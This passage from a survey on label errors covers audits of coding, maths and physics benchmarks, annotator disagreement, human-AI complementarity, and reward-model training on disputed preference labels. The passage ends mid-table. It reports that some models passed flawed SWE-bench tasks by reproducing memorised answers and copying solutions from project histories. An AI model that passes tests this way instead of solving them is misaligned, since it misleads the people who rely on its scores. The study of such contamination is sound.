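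Models can also fail together because they all lack the same information. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and checked the answer key for each question where at most one model agreed with it. They found two wrong answers in the key for a high-school exam and none in the keys for the other two exams. The other questions they checked were hard, depended on an image, or needed the result of an earlier question that the models had not seen. Questions of the last kind have correct keys and aren't difficult, but a screen based on model failures would always select them.

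The information can also be missing from ordinary annotation work. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes four models that searched companies' annual filings for thresholds in their debt agreements. When all four reported a threshold, human readers confirmed it in all 40 filings they sampled from one group. But the readers also found thresholds in filings where all four had reported none, and such shared misses made up an estimated 3.7% of the whole collection. The result depended on which documents counted as part of a filing. That rule affected all four models equally, so their agreement did not reveal the misses.

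### Coding, mathematics and physics

Builders most want to trust disagreement when they are making hard tests, and the audits of 2026 found many faults in such tests. OpenAI reported two audits of coding tests in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports the result of revising a mathematics test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of several physics tests, including the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Experts wrote the questions for that exam, and its builders looked for ones that the leading models of the time failed.

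| Test | How the auditors chose what to check | Finding | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 59.4% of the 138 flawed | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks that an automated filter flagged | 200 or 249 broken, depending on the reviewers | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation; no corrected ranking |
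| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review of the problems, then human review | Errors in 42% of problems | New version with 338 problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | Answers that the grading had marked wrong | Mostly errors in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, Claude Fable 5 from 47.0% to 75.7% |

In the two coding benchmarks, a model must change a real program, and hidden tests, which serve as the answer key, check whether the change works. Before SWE-bench Verified was released in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the builders kept 500. For the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks, and another team checked any fault they reported.

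The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. One description called for a tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, the tests for one task covered three bugs, but its description covered only one.

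The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 had trouble with. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full test, and the true share may be higher because the engineers did not examine the other 362. If nobody could fairly solve those 82 tasks, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, not far above the best reported score of 80.9%.

Some models could get past that limit unfairly because they had memorised answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce an original solution or specific wording for some of the tasks. A model that has memorised the expected answer will pass a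 faulty task, so an audit that checks only failed tasks will miss it. Memorisation also distorts rankings in favour of models that have seen more of the answers.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which it audited less than five months later. This time the filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, so it could also flag tasks that models had passed. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers judged each flagged task. They had to form their own view before looking at the filter's analysis, which reduced the risk that they would simply agree with it. The engineers found 34% of the whole test broken, compared with 27% in the agent-assisted review. Both figures could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

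The leading score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, higher than the share of tasks found sound in either review. Even if the best model solved every sound task, between 8 and 14 percentage points of its score must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that were too lenient and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. Selecting the tasks a model fails can't reveal these tests, because the model's wrong solution passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

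Test sets written by experts can also contain many errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that human review would follow. The June revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. That figure may include less serious errors, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how many fatal errors the AI-assisted review missed. But the human reviewers did not dismiss most of the flags. Scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable, because a change could come from corrected answers or from the different set of problems.

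The physics audit changed scores the most. On three tests drawn from public sources, experts found the test or its grading at fault in 148 of 152 audited cases and the models at fault in the other four. After corrections, average accuracy rose by 46 percentage points. On two of the three tests, most of the faults were in the automatic grading, which rejected correct answers.

On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, both models gained about 30 points. The same model stayed ahead, and its lead grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points, as one would expect if wrong answers in the key had obscured a real difference.

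The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, because an audit of only the failures can hardly lower a score. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and auditors discard 40 of its 50 failures as faulty. Its score rises from 50% to 83%, and any wrong answer that matched a wrong key still counts as correct. When Guo rescored ImageNet-Hard, successes as well as failures could change, and the best model gained only one point. The physics tests probably had far more serious faults, but a fair correction would also need experts to check a sample of the answers graded as correct.

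Smaller checks on hard questions have had less clear results. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) manually examined three suspect questions from GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. It found independent support for the answer key being wrong on one question. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

*Theoria* (2026), a system that checks solutions step by step, approved 105 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of these answers differed from the answer key. Four models then judged the nine disputes twice, under different conditions. Their judgments consistently favored the approved answer in two cases and the key in one, and left the other six unresolved.

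## Who turns out to be right when disputes are judged again

An expert can show that an answer key is wrong by calculating the GDP or rerunning the code. The only way to check a toxicity label, a preference between two replies or a political scientist's coding of a speech is to have someone judge the example again, and the second judgement can be as debatable as the first. Studies that judged disputes again found many human errors, but also many examples with no single right answer.

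### A direct count

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), a language model labelled 600 invented office requests with the permissions an AI agent would need to carry them out, such as reading email or running code. One reviewer labelled a random 60 without seeing the model's labels, then reviewed each disagreement. Of 20 disputed requests, the reviewer attributed 10 to human error and 8 to model error, and called 2 ambiguous.

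The 60 requests involved 688 yes-or-no decisions, and the reported accuracy implies that about 20 were disputed. If both sides were right wherever they agreed, the human labels were wrong in about 1.5% of all decisions but in half of the disputed ones.

Eighteen settled disputes are too few to show which side was more reliable, because the true share of human errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 78%. The reviewer had also assigned the original human labels, which may have biased the review towards them, and read the model's justification while judging, which may have biased it towards the model.

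The reviewer and the model also rated the sensitivity of the data in each request as low, medium or high. They disagreed on 24 of the 60 ratings, and this time the reviewer upheld the human rating 17 times and the model's six times, with one ambiguous case. A written company policy determines permissions, but no clear rule separates medium from high sensitivity. Without such a rule, a reviewer has little reason to change a first answer, so the 17 upheld human ratings may show consistency more than accuracy. Noyan considers the boundary ambiguous and left these ratings out of the evaluation.

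### Models and people split on the same texts

If several people label the same text, their labels can show whether a dispute comes from one person's mistake or from a text that people generally disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* did this for 14 published political science studies. Its three authors and 13 language models labelled 100 texts from each study under the same written rules, answering questions such as whether a text contains moral rhetoric.

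The main test leaves out one person at a time. A text counts as clear if the other two people agree on its label and ambiguous if they don't. The researchers then check how often the models' labels match those of the person left out. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models matched that person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

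When two of the three people disagree on an ambiguous text, the third must agree with one of them, because there are only two possible labels, and so is always in the 2–1 majority. The models therefore agreed with the majority on about two thirds of these texts and with the lone dissenter on the rest. Combining these figures with how often the people agreed gives a rough breakdown of the disputes a builder would see with only one person's label per text.

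| What the panel thinks of the label that the model rejects | Seven studies with higher agreement | Seven studies with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All three people chose it | 38% | 27% |
| The person and one other chose it | 31% | 38% |
| The other two people sided with the model | 30% | 35% |

In between 60% and 75% of the disputes, the three people disagreed among themselves, and in about a third of all disputes, the other two people would have overruled the one who gave the recorded label. The best candidates for hard examples are in the first row, where the model disagrees with all three people.

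These shares are averages over 13 models, including some small and old ones, so they may differ for the strongest models. The three people were doctoral students who had no training on the specific tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. They also drafted the rules with help from GPT-5.5, which may have made the wording easier for models to follow. People and models can share mistakes, so agreement doesn't show that anyone was right.

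Unclear rules caused at least some of the disagreement. In one study, researchers wrote clearer definitions and instructions for mixed cases, and everyone labelled the same texts again. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. Most recent models also agreed more with the people, although two small ones did worse under the longer instructions. Higher agreement doesn't guarantee better labels, because labelling by counting a keyword would produce almost perfect agreement and might miss the concept entirely.

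The researchers also had 165 crowd workers label 20 texts from each study. The crowd workers disagreed with each other more on the texts that the three researchers had disagreed on, but they agreed with the researchers less than recent models did. A pool labelled by crowd workers probably contains more careless errors than these breakdowns suggest.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a similar concentration in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on about half of the posts. A BERT classifier trained on the majority labels got about 20% of the undisputed test posts wrong and 42% of the disputed ones, so about two thirds of the posts that a failure screen would collect using this classifier were disputed.

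In 42.6% of the test posts that divided the annotators, nobody chose "normal", and the annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. They also highlighted the words that justified their choice. The average overlap in highlighted words, where 1 means identical words, was 0.59 for pairs of annotators who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted the same words but chose different labels.

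Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that annotators mostly read the posts alike but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. The overlap in their highlights makes careless reading less likely, but someone who read carefully and then clicked the wrong label would leave the same highlights. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the sources of annotator disagreement, distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Three votes per post are too few to tell a strict personal threshold, which is systematic, from an accidental click, which is random.

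### When a second look finds no clear error

Some researchers looked for wrong labels among the hardest examples and found mostly ambiguity. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems decide which of two plot summaries is more similar to a third. To find difficult cases, the organisers kept only those on which two language models disagreed. The first two annotators disagreed on 406 of the 1,237 cases, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.33.

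After the competition, the organisers re-examined the cases where few submitted systems matched the human label. They found highly ambiguous cases but no clear-cut errors. Two competing teams had relabelled 39 and 50 cases with their own annotators, who agreed with one another about as poorly as the original annotators had. One of these teams found that language models matched the official labels better than its human annotators did.

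The organisers nevertheless estimate that at least 11% of their labels differ from the ones an ideal judge would choose. They assume that every case has a right answer and infer from the disagreements that each annotator finds it 78% of the time.

The estimate and the re-inspection are compatible. The guidelines tell annotators to consider events, outcomes and themes, but not how to weigh them, so a reviewer can often defend either answer. Story order must still have influenced some labels, because annotators chose the first story about 58% of the time. A reviewer who reads one case at a time can't detect this bias if both answers are defensible.

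Preference data raise the same difficulty. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two collections in which several people compared the same pairs of model replies. People preferred different replies in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of the pairs with disagreement and sorted the causes into ten categories, with some pairs having several causes.

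| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Claiming to be unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
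| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

One request, for example, told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one reply the model described itself as a server, and in the other it produced a command prompt. People could reasonably prefer either reply.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of these disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator errors. This is plausible, but their list of causes has no category for careless mistakes, so they could not measure how common these were. The closest category is errors in a reply, which some annotators overlook and others consider unimportant. Someone who chose a reply without noticing it was false has arguably given a wrong label. The three researchers who classified the causes agreed only moderately with one another, with kappas just below 0.6.

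Reward models scored one reply above the other by about as much when people were divided as when people agreed. A pair can therefore have a large negative margin simply because the recorded choice came from someone who likes shorter answers.

### Whether the model's confidence shows who is right

Researchers can test whether a model's confidence shows which side of a dispute to believe if they have a trusted reference answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies that careful raters had marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with web search was right on 87.7% of them. Individual online workers were right on 75.1%, and their majority vote was right on 80.6%.

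The researchers then used the people's majority vote for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI's answer for the rest. This raised accuracy to 89.3%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

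With only two possible answers, one side of each dispute must be right, so the published accuracies limit how often each side could have been right. On the sentences where the model was more confident, it was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%, so the model must have been right in at least 70% of those disputes. On the sentences where the model was uncertain, people were right in at least 58% of disputes. The human label was wrong more often in disputes where the model was confident, as expected from the probability argument.

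Jain and colleagues also tested what to show people judging uncertain sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly but significantly worse on those it had judged incorrectly. In a later round, after the workers had become more accurate with practice, evidence made no significant difference, and showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together reduced accuracy. The model's justifications may have swayed Noyan's reviewer in the same way.

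In a broader follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gained much less from combining people and AI. They assembled 1,886 questions on general knowledge, long documents, fact-checking and detecting deception. On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of combining them reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above GPT-5-mini alone.

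The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule for when to trust people would have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. The researchers' rules relied on confidence, but the AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The figures also imply that the AI was right in about three quarters of the cases where only one side was right.

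This study can't show whether the true gain is 0.4 points or zero. Xu and colleagues calculate that it had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. They used a single model, and their raters were members of the public, some of whom had to answer graduate-level science questions. Experts might have won many more of the disputes. A builder should test whether confidence predicts the winner on a checked sample of the same task before using it to decide disputes.

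### What counts as right

These two studies used a reference answer to decide who was right. Judgement tasks have no such answer, and people disagree about what should replace it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for the people whose judgements train a model, each with its own standard for a right label.

In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, annotators label examples as the system's designers would if they had time. A label is right if it matches what the designers want, and the designers can overrule it freely. OpenAI's InstructGPT project mostly worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out many annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

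Designers can also use annotators to learn something they don't know. If the question is factual, such as whether a statement is true, expertise matters and a disagreement suggests that someone is wrong. If the question is what a community thinks, the division of opinion is the result, so designers have no reason to expect high agreement, and an answer key they wrote themselves would be a poor check.

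Finally, annotators can have authority, meaning that their decision settles a question because of who they are, somewhat as a legislature's does. Coyne argues that this requires a random or representative group and probably the developer's consent, so a lone crowd worker doesn't have it. OpenAI's collective alignment project rejected some of the changes suggested by its participants' rankings, so its participants are better described as providing evidence.

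Many instructions don't tell annotators which role they have. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, where annotators were asked to judge whether replies are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" and could do so by company policy, their own views or the community's. Two careful people can then give different labels because they are answering different questions, and Coyne suggests that this may partly explain the low agreement in such data.

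The same problem affects HH-RLHF, the preference dataset in which Wang, Zheng and colleagues treated clearly negative reward margins as probable errors. Anthropic let its crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A negative margin may therefore result from a worker's unusual but permitted interpretation.

Other researchers question whether every example has one right label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity, where context is missing, from vagueness, where the concept is poorly defined. Knowing that two players are friends may clarify an ambiguous message between them, but settling a dispute about where offensive language becomes hate speech requires a better definition.

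*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking annotators to mark every label they consider reasonable, instead of choosing only one. It models a forced choice as depending on three things: which labels the person would accept after careful thought, lapses of attention, and how the person picks when several labels seem acceptable. The third can create a dispute even when there is no disagreement about which labels are reasonable. A moderator and a model might both mark "toxic" and "not toxic" as reasonable, but pick different labels when limited to one.

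The effect can change which model a developer chooses. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) tested nine models on 11 rating tasks. Model judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the paper's method.

Researchers can also report results without deciding which label is right. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* suggests counting all ambiguous texts first as "no" and then as "yes". If 30 of 100 texts clearly contain moral rhetoric and another 10 are ambiguous, the share lies between 30% and 40%.

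Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. This is convincing as a claim about where values come from, since an action that nobody would endorse can't be in line with human values. It is a much weaker defence of a particular label, because a tired person can misreport a preference and people often change their answer when someone rewords the question.

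One remedy is to give people more time, discussion and relevant expertise so that they judge better. But even careful conclusions can depend on which arguments someone read first, so it may be better to look for an account of human values that allows for inconsistency. A good enough model might also predict what a committee would decide, so that the committee need not meet, but someone would still have to check at least a sample of the predictions against real human judgements. None of this gives human judgement priority on factual questions.

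### One message under each standard

The choice of standard can change how a builder classifies an example. The moderator marked the message "you are awful at this" as "not toxic", and the model marked it as "toxic". Suppose the two players are friends and the recipient wasn't upset. The people who wrote the company's rule say they never meant it to cover banter, but 60 of 100 randomly chosen players call the message toxic.

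| What decides the right label | Is the moderator's "not toxic" right? | Type of example |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule's writers intended (extension) | Yes | Hard, if other models also get it wrong |
| Whether the message upset the player (evidence about a fact) | Yes | Hard, if other models also get it wrong |
| What players think (evidence about a community) | Only in part; the full answer is 60% toxic, 40% not | Ambiguous |
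| A majority vote of a representative panel (authority) | No | Mislabelled |
| Any label that careful people can defend | Yes, but so is "toxic" | Ambiguous |
| People's judgement over a model's | Unclear, because people disagree | Ambiguous |

The last standard rules out accepting "toxic" merely because the model assigned that label, but it doesn't determine which group of people to believe. Under the authority standard, the result also depends on the voting rule. A company that required a two-thirds majority before calling a message toxic would keep the moderator's label.

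Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the right people for each. The games company could ask its policy staff whether the rule covers banter, and ask a representative sample of players whether such messages should be allowed. If the answers differ, the company may need to change its rule, but neither group has made a labelling error.

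## What happens when models are trained on disputed examples

A wrong label in training data can change how a model treats many other examples, whereas one in a test only gives a single answer the wrong mark. Developers who find disputed examples in their training data can keep them unchanged, give them extra weight, have people relabel them, flip their labels or drop them. Researchers have tried all five, but rarely on the same data. In some experiments the dispute is between a person and a model, and in others it is between two models or among several people.

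Whether to keep, flip, relabel or drop disputed examples depends partly on how many of their labels are wrong. Suppose every example has two possible labels, one of which is right, and a share w of the disputed labels are wrong. Keeping the labels leaves a share w wrong. Flipping them all leaves 1 − w wrong, so it helps only when w is above one half. Relabelling leaves as many errors as the new annotators make. If they are right 80% of the time, 20% of the labels will be wrong, which is worse than flipping when w is 0.9 (10% wrong) but much better when w is 0.6 (40% wrong). Dropping the examples removes all the wrong labels, but also all the hard examples.

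### Keeping the labels

Ordinary training already gives disputed examples extra weight. A reward model learns by minimising −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the recorded choice. This scales the update from each pair by 1 − p, which is also the pair's missing-probability score. By the standard formula, the weight would be 0.997 for the HH-RLHF pair with a margin of −5.86, 0.5 for a pair with a margin of zero, and about 0.0001 for the pair with a margin of 9.16. A wrong label therefore gets almost the maximum weight when the model gives it a very low probability.

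Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the damage from wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected replies in part of HH-RLHF and then training two small reward models. Swapping about 16% of the labels at random halved the average margin on the test pairs for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters needed about 33% for the same drop. Accuracy changed much less. Swapping 30% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 4.5 points.

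Wu then had the damaged models pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with an undamaged model. After 50% random swaps, the picks were no better than replies chosen at random. The damaged model's own scores still rose with the number of replies, so a builder who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu separately swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the highest margins (the easy ones) and the 30% with the lowest (the hard ones). Swapping the easy pairs changed the smaller model's choice on 23% of the test pairs, about as many as swapping a random 30% did. Swapping the hard pairs changed it on 40%, close to the 44% for swapping a random half of the labels, which leaves no information. The original labels on the hard pairs must have contained much of what the model needed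 to learn, because swapping them would have done little harm if they had been little better than coin tosses.

Uy found no such effect in the simulations of uncertainty sampling. This method may collect more wrong labels because it selects examples near the boundary between two classes, where annotators make more mistakes. Each wrong label there may also do more harm than one elsewhere.

To separate the effect of how many labels are wrong from the effect of which ones are wrong, Uy started each run with 20 correct labels and added 100 from simulated annotators who made more errors on harder examples. Uy then repeated the runs with errors spread at random, at a rate that gave the same share of wrong labels on average, so any remaining difference would come from where the errors fell. Across 24 comparisons, covering three datasets and eight noise rates, errors concentrated on difficult examples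 never did significantly more harm than random errors, and in two comparisons they did significantly less.

Uncertainty sampling also kept its average advantage over random selection on all three datasets, even when 30% of the pool's labels were wrong. But the advantage depended on the measure. On gamma-ray telescope data with no added noise, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) by 1.1 points. When Uy limited false alarms to 5%, though, the share of gamma rays found was 8.3 points lower with uncertainty sampling than with random selection.

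Uy trained simple classifiers on 120 rows of numbers, while Wu trained language models on 160,800 conversations. Of the many differences between the two studies, the most important is probably how many of the hard examples had wrong labels. Uy's annotators never had more than a 45% chance of error on any example, so most labels were right even in the hardest region, and the mistakes partly cancelled out. Wu reversed every label in the hard group, which consistently taught the model the opposite of what it would otherwise have learned. Selecting examples where human and model labels disagree can come closer to Wu's case, because it picks out the wrong labels themselves.

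### Disputed examples compared with random ones

Disputed examples are worth collecting only if they improve a model more than random ones would. The Adversarial NLI experiments suggest that they can, once people have confirmed the labels. More recently, Liu and colleagues at Google and UCLA tested the effect of putting disputed images in a safety classifier's prompt, without training the classifier.

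In one study, researchers generated images close to the limits of a written safety policy and had the classifier and three runs of a rater model label each one. An image counted as disputed if all three raters rejected the classifier's label or if the raters disagreed with each other. The raters then settled the label, and stronger models voted on the few images where the raters remained split. In a test on 98 unsafe images, the classifier always received the policy and, in most conditions, four labelled examples.

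| Examples in the prompt | Unsafe images missed |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| Four random examples | 38.8% |
| Four most similar, from 350 ordinary examples | 38.8% |
| Four most similar, from 50 disputed examples | 27.6% |

The advantage of the disputed examples is 11 images in a single run, so it could be partly luck. On a larger set of 872 unsafe images, the classifier missed 24.5% with disputed examples and 29.7% with ordinary ones. A different classifier, Gemma, missed 51.5% with disputed examples and 60.7% with ordinary ones. But when older models had generated and labelled the examples, disputed ones made almost no difference: the miss rate was 40.5%, compared with 41.3% for the policy alone. On Google's advertising data, disputed examples cut the share of missed violations by about 3 percentage points compared with the policy alone, and ordinary examples slightly increased it.

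Some of the improvement may come from the classifier labeling images unsafe more often, whether or not they are. The larger set contained only 46 safe images, too few for false alarms to affect precision much. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 20 of them with disputed examples and about 17 with the policy alone.

In this study, models judged every disputed image again before it was used to train the classifier. The results therefore don't support keeping disputed examples with their original labels.

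### Sending disputes to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to choose which preference pairs a person should review. The method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, starts with unlabelled pairs. GPT-4o picks the better reply in each pair, following a short description of the task. The researchers train a reward model on these labels, use it to score the replies in the same pairs, and rank the pairs by the margin between the two scores.

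The reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o's labels at the top of the list, and those labels are probably right. The labels at the bottom conflict with what the reward model learned from the other labels. The method flips the labels with the most negative margins without human review and sends pairs with less extreme margins to people for labeling. A new reward model then trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on pairs from the upper part of the list. The researchers leave out a wide band of doubtful pairs in the early rounds and narrow it as the labels improve.

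Each round uses human labels for 4% of a random quarter of the dataset, or 1% of the whole. The total is 6% of HH-RLHF after six rounds and 7% of TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, after seven. The reward model from the last round then labels the whole dataset.

Xu and colleagues tested the labels by using them to train a small language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the model's replies from before and after this training. The table shows how often Claude preferred the trained model's replies.

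| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for all pairs, partly flipped | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat random selection by 5.6 and 2.5 points with the same number of human labels, but the two conditions differed in more than the choice of pairs. In the random condition, the researchers added the human labels to GPT-4o's but did not repeat them, leave out doubtful pairs or relabel the dataset at the end.

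These extra steps made a large difference. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, five rounds of the full method raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When Xu and colleagues chose pairs by margin but did not repeat the human labels or leave out doubtful pairs, accuracy reached only 75.8%. Much of RLTHF's lead over random selection may therefore come from how it used the human labels. A fair test would give randomly chosen pairs the same treatment.

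Repeating each human label four times to give it extra weight worked better than using it once or eight times. A single copy had too little influence in the early rounds, when there were few human labels, and too many copies increased the risk that the model would overfit to those few pairs.

The "human" labels in these experiments came from the existing datasets rather than from new annotation. Xu and colleagues report that wrong human labels were mixed in with the hard pairs that the method sends to people, so the method was more likely to pick up wrong answers and pass them on to later rounds. They expect fewer such mistakes in real use, because annotators would have fewer pairs to label and be less overworked. That is plausible for careless mistakes, but not for mistakes caused by the difficulty of the pairs.

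The instructions and tools that annotators receive also affect how much their checking helps. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of having people check preference labels for a reward model. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, their work raised the model's average test score by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between the three groups of pairs. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also received a description of the task and of what a good reply should contain, and to 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and code.

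Asking people to confirm a recorded choice is also risky. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of replies and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply. An annotator who sees the old label may defend it in the same way, so asking for a fresh judgement is safer.

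### Flipping the labels

To deal with wrong human labels, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original labels and flipped every label that the model gave a negative margin. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then trained separate language models on the data before and after flipping. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With about 4,000 test prompts, the TL;DR gain is small enough to be chance.

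Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping labels corrected more errors than it introduced. This is likely for HH-RLHF, but the evidence is indirect because nobody checked the flipped labels. Flipping labels with a reward model also makes them more consistent, and consistent labels are easier to learn even if some are wrong. The judge was another language model, which may share some of the reward model's preferences.

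It's also unclear how many HH-RLHF labels were wrong originally. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on about 63% of pairs. If every pair had one right answer and both groups made independent errors at the same rate, each group would be wrong about 25% of the time, which matches the share of labels that Xu and colleagues flipped. Wu infers from the same agreement figure that 10% to 15% of labels were wrong. In that case, the reward model reversed correct labels on at least 10% of all pairs.

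The improvement seems to contradict Wu's finding that swapping low-margin labels nearly destroys a reward model, but the two studies may have swapped labels on different kinds of pairs. Xu and colleagues flipped only labels with negative margins, while Wu describes the low-margin pairs as ambiguous, which suggests margins near zero. Wu does not specify which model's margins defined the groups, so it isn't possible to tell how much the two studies' pairs overlapped.

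The flipped labels then served as the human labels in all the RLTHF experiments, so the simulated annotators never gave an answer that the first reward model had rejected. Real annotators sometimes would, by mistake or because of an unusual preference, so RLTHF would probably be less accurate with them. The "human" labelling that RLTHF beat on win rate also used these model-revised labels.

The Skywork project flipped labels on a much larger scale and had people check some of the results. Its researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. In the first stage, covering about a million pairs, people verified some of the labels, and language models labelled other pairs using similar verified pairs in the prompt as a guide.

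The researchers also used the reward model's mistakes to choose which pairs to label next. They retrieved eight similar pairs from the unverified pool for each verified pair the model got wrong, and as few as one for each pair it got right with high confidence. This focused labeling on the kinds of pairs the model got wrong. Because people had verified the labels used to identify these mistakes, the extra retrieval was unlikely to result from a wrong label.

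In the second stage, the researchers checked the remaining labels against two reward models instead of having people label pairs by hand. One model was trained only on the verified pairs, and the other was the best model from the first stage. The researchers kept pairs where the models' scores matched the recorded choice and tried flipping the labels on the pairs they had discarded. People then judged random samples of both groups. The table also shows the results of using older reward models for this step.

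| Reward model that decided | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained only on verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models together | 86% | 92% |

If labels were flipped using the smaller, older model, 43% of the flipped labels would be wrong, so ordinary annotators would probably do better. With the two new models together, only 8% would be wrong, and few annotators could match that. Liu and colleagues at Skywork do not report how many pairs people judged, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the old and new models is large.

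An experiment from the first stage directly compares keeping, dropping and flipping. The scores are averages over several tests of reward models after eight rounds. In the version without human guidance, language models and the current reward model checked the labels without using any verified pairs.

| Treatment of rejected labels | With human guidance | Without human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 72.2 | 72.2 |
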